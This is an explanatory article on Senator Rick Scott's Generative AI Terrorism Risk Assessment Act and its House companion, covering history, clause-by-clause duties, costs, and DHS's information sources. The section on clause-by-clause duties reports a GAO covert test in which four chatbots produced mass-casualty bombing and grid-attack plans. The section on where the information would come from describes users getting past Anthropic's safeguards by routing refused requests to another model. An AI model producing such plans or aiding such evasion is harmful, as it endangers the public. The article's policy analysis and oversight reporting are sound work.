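# Rick Scott's bill for public reports on terrorist use of AI

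## The bill and how it reached the Senate

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (S. 4762) is a United States Senate bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to publish a yearly assessment of how terrorists use generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, introduced it in June 2026. The text that Scott posted, the U.S. Senate's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, gives instructions only to the Secretary of Homeland Security and to other federal agencies, which would have to share what they know. It would not require AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hand over records, test their models or change them.

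DHS would have to give Congress the first assessment within a year of the bill becoming law, and another in each of the five years after that. *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's report on a nearly identical House bill, includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the House bill would cost less than $500,000 from 2026 to 2030. That averages less than $100,000 a year, roughly one analyst's salary.

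### The basic terms

Generative AI includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and programs that make pictures, clone voices or produce video. The bill's definition covers models that imitate patterns in their training data to make "derived synthetic content". The House Committee on Homeland Security contrasted this with older AI, which mostly sorts and analyzes data. The bill would not require DHS to report on a terrorist group's use of face-recognition software to pick out a target, because that software is AI but not generative AI.

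A designated foreign terrorist organization is a foreign group that the State Department has listed under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas are on the list. A purely American group cannot be listed, however violent, because the law applies only to foreign organizations. The bill relies on this list for organizations, though it also mentions individuals.

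Much of what the US government learns about terrorism inside the country starts with local police, who share it through fusion centers. These are state or city offices where local, state and federal agencies pool information on threats. A county detective who found AI-made ISIS posters on a suspect's phone might send a report to the nearest center, which could pass it to DHS. The states, not DHS, own the centers. The bill would require DHS to review what the centers gather about terrorist use of generative AI and send information back to them.

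Scott's bill, S. 4762, is also a companion bill to H.R. 1736 in the House, meaning that the two have the same or nearly the same text. The House and the Senate must pass identical wording before a bill can go to the president, so a supporter in the second chamber often introduces a matching bill there. Most of the legislative history belongs to the House bill.

### Through the House in 2025

August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 1736 on 27 February 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) lists two other Republicans, Michael Guest of Mississippi and Gabe Evans of Colorado, as original cosponsors. Pablo José Hernández of Puerto Rico, a Democrat, cosponsored it later. The House sent the bill to its Committee on Homeland Security, which referred it the same day to its Subcommittee on Counterterrorism and Intelligence.

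The subcommittee held a hearing five days later, on 4 March, on how terrorists use the internet and online networks for recruitment and radicalization. Four witnesses testified: Daveed Gartenstein-Ross of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Daniel Flesch of the Heritage Foundation and Kurt Braddock of American University. The House Committee on Homeland Security later wrote that this hearing "informed" the bill. Pfluger had filed the bill before the hearing, though the testimony may well have informed the amendments. The hearing's announced subject covered only half of what the bill now asks for. The committee listed no hearing on the other half, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

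On 25 March the subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by voice vote, according to *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), an entry on the legislation tracker LegiScan. Nothing further happened until 3 September, when the full committee approved a replacement text from Pfluger by 21 votes to 0. The congressman argued that day that the use of generative AI was rising, "with new models coming online more and more frequently", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Pfluger’s GenAI threat assessment bill heads to full House for action*.

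The committee also proposed replacing the long title, which referred to threats from "terrorist organizations utilizing generative artificial intelligence applications", with one that refers to "the use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism". The new title is broad enough to include a person acting alone, and the amended text covers actions by "a foreign terrorist organization or individual".

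In its report of 12 November, the committee justified the bill by saying that ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas use generative AI to "automate and amplify propaganda on a massive scale". It also argued that people were finding the results harder to tell from real footage. The four-paragraph explanation describes no particular incident and gives no figures, so it offers little support for the phrase "massive scale". This is perhaps not surprising, since the bill's purpose is to have someone else collect the evidence.

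The full House took up the bill on 19 November 2025 under "suspension of the rules", a shortcut for bills that leaders expect to pass easily. The procedure limits debate to forty minutes, bars amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of Congress, shows that the House considered the bill between one on terrorist threats from Syria and another on school security. Time marks in the transcript indicate that the debate took less than ten minutes. Guest, Pfluger and Daniel Goldman, a New York Democrat who managed his party's time, spoke in favor, and no one spoke against. The House then passed the bill by voice vote and adopted the new title.

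Rep. August Pfluger's office, in a release headed *PASSED*, described the vote as unanimous. Nobody can confirm that, because a voice vote doesn't record how each member voted. A safer reading is that the bill had open support from both parties and no member cared enough to demand a recorded vote. The Senate received the bill the next day, 20 November, and referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Senate Homeland Security Committee).

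### Scott's companion bill

The House bill had been with that committee for more than six months when Scott introduced the Senate version. The legal date of introduction is 11 June 2026, as given in the official text, the U.S. Senate's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026). Scott's office announced the introduction as happening "today" on 15 June, in *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026).

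The copy that Scott posted online is headed "1st Session". The first session of this Congress was in 2025, so Senate drafters probably wrote the text that year, some months before a sponsor filed it. They clearly worked from the House bill. The Senate version moves the definitions to the front and tidies a few phrases, but it keeps the same duties and repeats a typo in a House heading, which reads "Entitles" instead of "Entities".

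Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was the only cosponsor on the first day. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, appears to have joined later. The official text from 11 June lists only Scott and Lummis, but the WeVote Project's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), a bill tracker's page, also lists Blackburn, and LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) counts three Republican sponsors. No Democrat had joined by September 2026, whereas in the House the bill had a Democratic sponsor and a Democrat spoke for it on the floor.

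Scott did not explain in his announcement why he filed a second bill when the committee already had H.R. 1736, which the House had passed. H.R. 1736 is procedurally well ahead. If the Senate passed it unchanged, it would go straight to the president, whereas S. 4762 would still need a vote in the House. A companion bill does give the idea a senator with a reason to push for it, and its list of cosponsors shows colleagues who supports it, but S. 4762 probably adds little else.

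### What the sponsors said

In the June announcement, Scott said that AI was opening new possibilities, but that "it's naïve to think only well-intentioned Americans are using it." Scott also wanted to keep Americans "safe and informed of the threats we all face", which makes the public one of the intended readers. Pfluger focused instead on law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, saying in the same announcement that they need "a comprehensive understanding of how bad actors are weaponizing AI". The two aims can conflict, because the government often will not publish the details most useful to investigators.

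Lummis gave a third reason, which best explains why the bill places no requirements on companies. She called AI essential to American prosperity and said the bill would help the country understand the threat "without limiting the innovation that keeps America at the forefront of advancement". A reporting duty on DHS clearly does not limit innovation, but she might not have supported a bill that required developers to test or restrict their models.

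In the House debate, Goldman credited AI with medical breakthroughs and faster work, then turned to its harms, citing "biased and discriminatory algorithms and deepfake videos" and counting terrorist use among them. He called the measure "a commonsense bill that will help the Department get ahead of terrorism threats". Pfluger similarly argued that the government had to prepare before the threats materialized, saying "Our response cannot be reactive." These arguments fit a little awkwardly with the bill's text, which tells DHS to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year. A yearly review of past incidents can help with planning, but it is a slow way to get ahead of threats.

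Pfluger told the House that terrorist groups had "without a doubt" already built generative AI into their operations. *Legislation to Monitor AI Threats Up for House Vote* (Adams, 2025) quoted him on the same day as saying that such groups were "actively" weaponizing it. Yet the bill has Congress declare that the challenges "are not well understood". These claims are compatible, because Congress can know that ISIS makes propaganda with AI and still have little idea whether it wins over anyone whom older methods would have missed. If the bill has a good justification, it is the need to answer that question, which the sponsors spent little time on.

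No one mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the House debate or in the statements in Scott's announcement, although help with such weapons is one of the two kinds of incident that DHS would have to analyze. The speakers talked about propaganda, recruitment, training and attacks in general. Goldman told the House that DHS would analyze incidents in which terrorists used AI to "plot attacks", and Scott's office likewise described a bill about groups planning attacks. Those descriptions are less precise than the bill's text, which has no separate entry in its list of incidents for planning an attack with guns or ordinary explosives.

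A news headline about the bill used the phrase "new national security threats", which does not appear in Scott's announcement, the bill or the House debate. The nearest match in the debate is Guest's remark that the technology "poses new and heightened risks to our homeland security". The bill has Congress call terrorist use of generative AI "a national security threat". The headline may paraphrase both.

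### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has moved since it reached the Senate Homeland Security Committee, as far as the public record shows. In September 2026, LegiScan listed only the 11 June referral for S. 4762, and the last action it listed for H.R. 1736 was the referral of 20 November 2025. No committee vote on either bill was publicly known by early December.

Little time is left, but the measure could still get through Congress in two ways. The Senate could pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which takes minutes and needs no recorded vote, though a single senator can block it. Negotiators could instead add the text to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which often includes small measures that never get their own vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that, as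 of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced another. It is unconfirmed whether either version includes the terrorism assessment.

If both routes fail, the two bills die when the current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and the House vote of November 2025 no longer counts. Pfluger and Scott could introduce the same text again under new numbers, but both chambers would have to start over. In the Senate the bill would probably return to the same committee, where Scott's party would no longer decide which bills to take up. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, takes the chair in January and plans an early hearing on AI risks, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

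## What the bill would require, clause by clause

If Scott or Pfluger reintroduces the bill in 2027, the new version will probably start from Scott's current Senate text. That text fills eight pages of large type and has four sections: a short title, definitions, a statement of opinion and a set of duties. Only section 4, on duties, would impose any requirements.

### The statement that the threat is "not well understood"

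Section 3 is a "sense of Congress", meaning a formal opinion. It calls the challenges "not well understood" and says that DHS "must take steps to recognize, assess, and address" the threat. Despite the word "must", the section would not bind anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) explains that such passages have no force of law, even in a bill that the president signs. Agencies still pay attention to them because Congress sometimes turns an ignored opinion into a binding rule.

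The word "address" appears only in this non-binding section. Section 4 would require DHS to study the threat, recommend measures and share information. The department could publish six reports without acting on its own recommendations and still comply with every binding clause.

### The yearly assessment

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to send Congress an assessment each year "in consultation with" the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. This is a fairly weak requirement, because the director could comment and supply material but could not veto the assessment. If DHS analysts thought a chatbot had helped a terrorist cell and intelligence analysts doubted it, DHS could publish its own view.

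Each assessment would need two parts. The first is an analysis of incidents from the previous calendar year in which "a foreign terrorist organization or individual" used generative AI, or tried to, either to spread violent extremist messages and help radicalize and recruit people, or to improve the ability to develop or deploy CBRN weapons. Failed attempts count, so if DHS knew that a chatbot had refused to help someone plan a poisoning, it would have to cover the case. The bill does not define "incident", so DHS would have a lot of discretion over which cases to include.

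The two purposes are a minimum, and DHS could add others, such as planning an attack with guns or ordinary explosives. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress, published the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mascaro reported that two produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two produced plans to attack the electrical grid with drones or firearms. If a terrorist obtained plans like these, DHS could describe the case in its assessment, but the bill would not require it to.

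The second part is a set of recommendations on "appropriate measures" to counter the terrorism threats that the organization or individual poses. The clause doesn't mention AI. Read literally, it would let DHS recommend more border screening or tighter financial sanctions on ISIS without recommending anything about chatbots. It also doesn't specify who should carry out the recommendations, and nobody would have to reply to them. DHS could still use the clause to propose new duties for AI companies, which makes it the most likely way for the bill to affect them.

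DHS may draw on its "existing products", meaning bulletins and reports its analysts have already written. This sensibly avoids duplicated work, but a thin assessment compiled from old bulletins could also satisfy the law.

### Privacy check, publication and briefing

The secretary would have to coordinate each assessment so that it complies with the law and with protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. These protections matter in a report about individuals, some of whom may only have posted ugly material or typed an alarming question. The bill doesn't specify how compliance should be checked or who should check it.

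The main report would have to be unclassified, though DHS could add a classified annex. DHS would have to post the unclassified part on a public website, after removing anything marked For Official Use Only or exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The bill sets no deadline for the posting, so DHS could give Congress the report on time and put it online months later.

Another law partly fills that gap. *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, a guide from the Government Publishing Office, tells agencies to send the office a copy of any report Congress requires, between 30 and 60 days after Congress receives the original. The office then posts the copy on GovInfo, its public website. There are exceptions, but an unclassified report of this kind should normally appear there even if DHS is slow to post its own copy.

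Within 30 days of submitting each assessment, the secretary would also have to brief the committees that receive it. A committee could decide, after consulting the secretary, that the head of another agency, such as the FBI director, should attend. Members could then ask about the classified annex or about cases that DHS left out.

Six committees would receive the assessment. The Senate committees are Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; Intelligence; and Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The House committees are Homeland Security; Intelligence; and Energy and Commerce. The two commerce committees handle much of the legislation on technology companies, so the report would reach members who could regulate AI developers. The Judiciary committees, which oversee the FBI, are not on the list, although the FBI would probably supply much of the material.

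### The exchange with fusion centers and federal agencies

The bill's last part covers information sharing. DHS would have to review the information that fusion centers gather, add it "as appropriate" to its own files, and send information back to the centers. The centers would have no duty to collect anything, so if none of them looked for AI use in their cases, DHS would have nothing to review and would still be in compliance.

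Under the Senate wording, DHS must share with the centers the information that the centers themselves gathered. A center in Ohio would therefore learn what a center in Texas had found, but the clause would not entitle either of them to see what the FBI or the CIA had told DHS.

Federal agencies would have a firmer duty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI, the other intelligence agencies and any other agency the secretary considers necessary "shall share" what they know about the threat with DHS. The bill attaches this duty to the exchange with fusion centers, not to the yearly assessment. That looks like a drafting quirk, because nothing would stop DHS from using the same material in its report. The sharing duties also have no end date, so they would continue after the last assessment.

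### A timetable, assuming enactment on 1 March 2027

For example, if a reintroduced bill with the same text became law on 1 March 2027, the first assessment would be due by 1 March 2028, and one more would be due each year for the next five years.

| Report | Due by | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 March 2028 | January to December 2027 |
| Second | 1 March 2029 | January to December 2028 |
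| Third | 1 March 2030 | January to December 2029 |
| Fourth | 1 March 2031 | January to December 2030 |
| Fifth | 1 March 2032 | January to December 2031 |
| Sixth | 1 March 2033 | January to December 2032 |

If DHS published each report on its due date, the incidents in it would be two to fourteen months old. If the public had to wait for the GovInfo copy, which DHS could send as late as 30 April, the oldest would be almost sixteen months old. Several new generations of AI models typically come out in that time. In the spring of 2028, readers might still learn something about ISIS from a report on how it used the chatbots of January 2027, but they would learn much less about what the latest chatbots could do for it.

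A March due date would help keep the reports current. If the president signed the bill on 1 December 2027 instead, the first report would be due on 1 December 2028 and would still cover 2027, so its oldest incidents would be 23 months old. But the March date would give DHS only two months after the end of each year to gather the last cases, write the analysis, consult the Director of National Intelligence and complete the privacy check.

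Some incidents could also go unreported. If investigators discovered in 2029 that someone had asked a chatbot for help with a nerve agent in 2027, the case would fall outside the year that the next report had to cover, though DHS could include it voluntarily. Late reports could also leave gaps, because the bill doesn't specify whether the "immediately preceding" year runs back from the deadline or from the day DHS submits the report. A first report due in March 2028 but submitted in January 2029 might cover 2028 and omit 2027.

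### What the cost estimate implies

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) that the House bill would cost less than $500,000 over 2026 to 2030, mostly for writing the reports. The office expected the exchange with fusion centers to add an insignificant amount, because DHS already exchanges information with them. It also found that the bill would impose no mandates on the private sector or on state and local governments. The Senate bill has nearly the same duties, so its cost should be about the same.

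If the House bill had become law in early 2026, four reports would have come due before the end of the 2030 budget year, at an average of less than $125,000 each. After benefits and overhead, that would probably pay for several months of an experienced analyst's time, plus some hours from lawyers and managers.

An estimate that small suggests that DHS would compile existing information rather than do original research. The Budget Office based its figure on the cost of similar activities, and it evidently did not expect DHS to hire engineers to test AI models, follow hundreds of Arabic-language propaganda channels, or interview recruits about what had persuaded them. By comparison, GAO's audit of the four chatbots ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and produced a 61-page report. DHS could do original research of that kind, because the estimate is a forecast and not a spending limit, but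 it would have to take the money from other work unless Congress later provided more.

The estimate also casts doubt on what the bill's supporters expected. The House Committee on Homeland Security wrote that better sharing through fusion centers would "help to close critical gaps in national security". If the Budget Office is right that DHS already does most of this sharing, the clause would change little, and the bill's value would depend almost entirely on the reports.

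### How the text changed

The bill has had three main versions: the House bill as introduced in February 2025, the House bill as passed that November, and the Senate bill of June 2026. Nearly all the substantive changes came between the first two. Pfluger made them himself in the replacement text that the committee approved, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* (2025).

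| | House bill, introduced | House bill, passed | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Designated foreign terrorist organizations and "any entity engaged in terrorism" | Designated foreign terrorist organizations and individuals | Same as House bill, passed |
| First report due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Privacy and civil rights check | Three named DHS offices, before release | The secretary, no office named | The secretary, no office named |
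| Classified annex | Only to protect intelligence sources and methods | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Left out of public version | Nothing specified | For Official Use Only and legally exempt material | Same as House bill, passed |
| Duty on FBI and intelligence agencies to share | None | Yes | Yes |
| Sent to fusion centers | "Such information" | "Such information" | What the centers gathered |

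The most important change is to the definition of a terrorist organization. The original definition covered any group on the State Department's list and any entity engaged in terrorism as the Homeland Security Act of 2002 defines it. That act's definition covers crimes that endanger human life or could destroy critical infrastructure, if the apparent aim is to intimidate the population or coerce a government. It requires no foreign connection. A violent American militia would have counted, and so would a foreign group that the State Department had not yet listed.

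Pfluger's replacement dropped the second branch and added the words "or individual", which narrowed the bill for groups and widened it for people acting alone. If an American neo-Nazi group used an image generator to make recruiting posters, DHS would no longer have to analyze the case as the work of a group, because the group cannot be on the State Department's list. But if a single member made the posters, DHS might have to analyze that member's conduct as an individual's.

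Whether the bill covers an American acting alone depends on how one reads the phrase "a foreign terrorist organization or individual". It does if "foreign" applies only to the organization, but not if it applies to the individual too. The committee's explanation doesn't settle this, because it refers in one place to "foreign terrorists" and in another to "foreign terrorist organizations and individuals". Sen. Rick Scott's office described the Senate bill as covering "designated terrorist organizations" and didn't mention individuals. The broader reading, which includes Americans, is probably more natural because the amended title refers to the use of generative AI "for terrorism", but a cautious DHS lawyer could defend either.

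The committee gave no public reason for dropping undesignated groups. Using the State Department's list may help DHS by giving it a clear test and sparing it the politically and legally risky job of deciding which American organizations are terrorist. But the assessment could miss organized domestic extremism, which DHS has at least as much reason to study as ISIS propaganda.

In the March example, the one-year rule would delay the first report by six months but make it more up to date. Under the original 180-day rule, the report would have been due on 28 August 2027 and would have covered 2026, so some incidents would have been almost twenty months old by then.

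Of the other changes, the duty on the FBI and the intelligence agencies to share information is a clear improvement, since without it DHS would have had to rely on their goodwill. But the bill no longer requires DHS to coordinate with its offices for legal matters, privacy, and civil rights and civil liberties before sending out the assessment, so a secretary could run the check without any of them. The looser rule on the annex also gives DHS more freedom to keep findings from the public.

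The House bill says DHS must send fusion centers "such information", which could arguably include DHS's own information on the subject. The Senate bill refers specifically to what the centers gathered, which rules out that broader reading. The change may matter, though it was perhaps meant only as a tidier cross-reference.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill authorizes no new money. Any spending would depend on funds that Congress provides separately, as the Budget Office noted.

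The bill contains no penalty for a late or missing report. Committee members could complain, call the secretary to a hearing or threaten the department's budget, but they can do all of that already. The bill also doesn't provide for anyone outside DHS to review the assessment. It doesn't require the department to explain how it searched for incidents or to use the same method each year, so a rise from ten incidents to thirty might only mean that analysts had looked harder.

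This bill would place no duties on AI developers. A bipartisan bill proposed by other members of Congress in July 2026 would go much further, letting DHS order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

The bill would not require companies to report suspected terrorist use, which is probably the most serious omission for the assessment. When someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with a weapon or a recruiting video, the company that runs it often has the only record of the request. DHS could ask for such records, and a company might well provide them, but the bill would give the department no new power to require them.

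## Where the information would come from

DHS would learn of most cases from investigations by local police, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. AI companies probably know of many more cases that never reach the government.

### From a suspect's phone to DHS

The county detective who found the AI-made ISIS posters would probably fill in a suspicious activity report, a short form police use to record possible signs of terrorism. An analyst at the fusion center would check it against a national standard and, if it passed, enter it in a database that other centers, DHS and the FBI can search. A DHS intelligence officer stationed at the center might also report it to headquarters.

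The report could easily omit the suspect's use of AI. The 2015 version of the standard lists sixteen kinds of behavior to look for, such as testing a building's security or stockpiling weapons, and using AI is not one of them. The detective might write only "ISIS propaganda". If nobody noted how the suspect made the posters, a DHS analyst who searched the database for "AI" or "ChatGPT" a year later would miss the case.

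Police are best placed to find AI use once they have seized a phone or laptop. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, police found his questions to ChatGPT about explosives and showed some of them to reporters within a week. They learn much less about people who never become suspects, and they may not recognize a cloned voice or an AI-generated picture.

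The FBI would know more about the serious cases, because its terrorism task forces usually take those over. It can also use a warrant to get a suspect's chat records from the AI company. But it may not want DHS to describe an open investigation or a case awaiting trial. The CIA and the National Security Agency gather foreign intelligence, and might learn from an intercepted message that an ISIS media team had started using a video generator. Most of what they know is classified, so it would be easier to include in the annex than in the public report.

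The bill would require these agencies to share information but sets no deadline or format. DHS would also have to consult the Director of National Intelligence, who has fewer people to help. The director's office was losing 30% of its staff in July 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*.

DHS has had trouble with its own channels too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that same month, in *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*, that hackers had broken into the Homeland Security Information Network, which government, foreign and private partners use to exchange sensitive but unclassified material. DHS isolated the affected systems and began a forensic review, Edwards (2026) reported in *DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident*. A center that read about the breach might hesitate to post details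 of a named suspect who had not been charged.

### The record of the fusion centers

The best-known official review of fusion centers is a damning report that the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2012 after a two-year inquiry. The subcommittee's staff examined 610 draft reports that DHS officers at the centers had filed over thirteen months in 2009 and 2010. DHS had canceled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published had some connection to terrorism, and the subcommittee found none that had uncovered a terrorist plot.

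DHS replied that the findings were out of date and that the investigators had refused to look at relevant intelligence. Republican majority staff on the House Committee on Homeland Security visited 32 centers for their own 2013 report. Their assessment was more favorable, but they also found that the network was falling short of its potential.

Both reviews are too old to settle how good the centers are now. The Senate's findings are still a warning for this bill, because a one-line note that a suspect "used AI" is the kind of thin report that DHS reviewers were throwing out. Police groups value the system. In July 2025, the National Fusion Center Association and associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and state investigators told DHS that cuts to its intelligence office could weaken their ability to share information and respond to threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Warned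 to Avoid Deep Intelligence Cuts by Law Enforcement* (2025). These groups have an interest in federal support, but they also use the information.

Civil liberties groups, by contrast, complain that the centers collect too much information about lawful politics. In 2009 Missouri's center told police in a document that militia members often supported Ron Paul or third-party presidential candidates, and the state withdrew the document after protests. Patel (2026) argued in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that a presidential order had turned the whole post-9/11 system of federal, state and local police cooperation against the administration's political opponents.

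Defenders point out that the centers must have written privacy policies to qualify for federal grants. DHS also has a civil rights office, but closed it in March 2025 and then planned to rebuild it with a fraction of the staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Oversight Teams to Return With Tiny Staff in Trump Plan* (2025). The 2026 spending bill included money for the office, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary of the bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

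"Violent extremist messaging" is a loose category, so a center that looked for AI-made examples for the assessment could end up putting people who post legal memes into a terrorism database.

### The office that would probably write the report

The bill assigns the reports to the secretary, who would most likely pass the work to the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A). I&A helps run the federal side of the fusion center network and belongs to the intelligence community, so it has access to classified material.

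In mid-2025, DHS planned to cut its Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) from about 1,000 people to 275, according to CBS News' *DHS to cut 75% of staff in its intelligence office*. DHS told CNN's Lybrand that it was removing redundant roles and "non-critical programs". Senior Democrats on the homeland security and intelligence committees called the plan "drastic and unilateral" in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025). DHS paused the plan within days, then shrank the office more gradually, partly by offering staff paid leave if they agreed to resign. I&A had about 500 full-time employees by late 2025, according to Government Executive's *DHS to fold intelligence office into headquarters under Trump's 2027 budget plan* (2026).

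The DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) has five hundred people, enough to write one report a year. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what form the office will take when the first report is due. President Trump's 2027 budget proposed folding it into DHS headquarters, which would save about $53 million if Congress agrees. An administration official said I&A would stay in the intelligence community, according to Defense One's *DHS intelligence revamp would keep it answerable to nation's top spy* (2026).

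In November 2025, the House Intelligence Committee privately considered a provision that would have barred the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) from gathering and analyzing intelligence, leaving it to pass on what other agencies had found. Congress ultimately left the provision out, Legis1 reported. If it had passed, I&A could hardly have written the "analysis of incidents" that Scott's bill asks for.

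Pfluger, who wrote the House version of the AI bill, is also trying to reshape I&A. His H.R. 7443 would make I&A put state and local agencies and private companies ahead of other intelligence agencies. In March 2026 he introduced another bill, which would move I&A from a headquarters-based to a field-based model within two years, according to his office. More analysts would sit near the detectives who find the cases, which should help with collection, but the move might also leave fewer people in Washington with time to write a long report for Congress.

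I&A's past work gives some reason for caution. During the 2020 protests, its analysts collected intelligence on journalists and demonstrators in Portland (Government Executive, 2025), and a top official lost their job over it. A 2022 oversight report found that the office had seen online threats before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and failed to share them in time. A report on extremist messaging could go wrong in either way, by collecting too much or passing on too little.

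GAO also recommended that I&A set up procedures to complete the oversight work that law and policy require, including a yearly evaluation report to the secretary, and DHS agreed. The recommendation suggests that I&A has not reliably produced the annual reports already required of it.

### What the AI companies know

Unless police seize a suspect's phone, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only one that could notice a request for help. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, but it has no equivalent requirement for terrorism. A company may voluntarily give the government a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, and it must comply with a valid warrant, but investigators need to suspect someone already to get a warrant. The bill would not change these rules.

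Several companies publish reports on misuse. The fullest recent example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the covert copying of its models.

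Terrorism is not one of the seven categories. Most of the cases involve governments, their contractors or ordinary criminals. The closest case to terrorism is probably a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write missile software. Anthropic did not say whether its members were Houthis, according to AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026). A DHS analyst could not learn from these categories how often ISIS supporters ask Claude for recruiting posters.

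Anthropic found most of the cases through its own detection systems and investigations. A tip from OpenAI led it to one of them, a Kenyan operation that produced political tweets in batches of fifty. To work out who was behind an account, its investigators combined technical records with what users revealed about themselves. Three Iranian propaganda operations, for example, hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. Their documents had official footers, and public sources confirmed the identities of some of the people involved.

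The company was fairly open about its doubts. It linked one operation to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence. It had only low confidence that someone recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it could not tie an anti-torpedo project to any specific organization. DHS could usefully copy this grading.

Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic released web domains, account names and other traces that researchers can investigate, but not the full conversations. In the biological cases, it also didn't name the institutions, countries or specific biological agents. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and said they "aren't typical misuse", so nobody can use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

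Anthropic also had business reasons to care how the report read. WDBO noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that fall, and a report full of cases in which it caught spies makes it look vigilant. But the same cases show people getting past its safeguards, and a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left some of them out.

Anthropic could see only part of what these users did. Some reached Claude through services that keep no record of the content. One platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and a Chinese military researcher ran a second model on an internal network. If a terrorist group downloads a model and runs it on its own computer, no company has a record of its use. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described AI labs as "becoming unlikely intelligence agencies". That description is fair, but each lab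 mostly watches its own customers.

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Its later reports added influence campaigns and scams. In January 2025, Google's threat analysts published a long study of Gemini's misuse, mostly by state-backed hackers and propagandists. Each company picks its own categories and dates, so DHS could not simply add their cases together.

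Australia has shown that a government can get figures by requiring them. Its online safety regulator made Google answer questions about terrorist material, and Google disclosed that it had received 258 user complaints, over nearly a year, about suspected terrorist or violent extremist deepfakes made with Gemini. The regulator published the number in March 2025 but did not know how many of the complaints were correct. The American reports mostly lack even this kind of figure on terrorism and generative AI.

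### When a company calls the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt others. Staff may refer a conversation to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Anthropic wrote in its September report that it would report users whose malicious purpose was obvious, but that skilled people usually hide theirs.

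Critics objected to OpenAI's policy because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a mistaken referral could send armed police to the home of someone writing a thriller. Six months later, the company was criticized for failing to refer a user. In June 2025 it had banned a user in British Columbia over chats about gun violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI told them it had loosened its criteria and would now refer such an account.

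The shooting was not a terrorism case, but the episode matters for the assessment because DHS would learn indirectly what companies find. When a company refers someone to the FBI over terrorism, the bill's sharing duty should bring the case to the department. What DHS learned would depend partly on each company's threshold for making referrals, so a jump in referrals after OpenAI loosened its criteria would not by itself show a rise in terrorist use.

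### Checking a case before it goes in

A careful analyst would ask who identified the culprit and whether anyone else did so independently. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, described many of the same cases as Basu and AsiaOne, but all three relayed Anthropic's findings, so they count as one source. Anthropic's account of a surveillance firm called S2T is stronger because journalists at Forbidden Stories, working from a leaked brochure, had described a similar S2T product in 2023.

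The analyst would also have to separate evidence from the culprits' boasts, because terrorist groups exaggerate. The same problem arose with a company selling election manipulation in Malaysia, whose dashboards showed millions of views and likes for its work. Anthropic saw the dashboards but could not verify the numbers, and the company had an obvious reason to inflate them for its clients.

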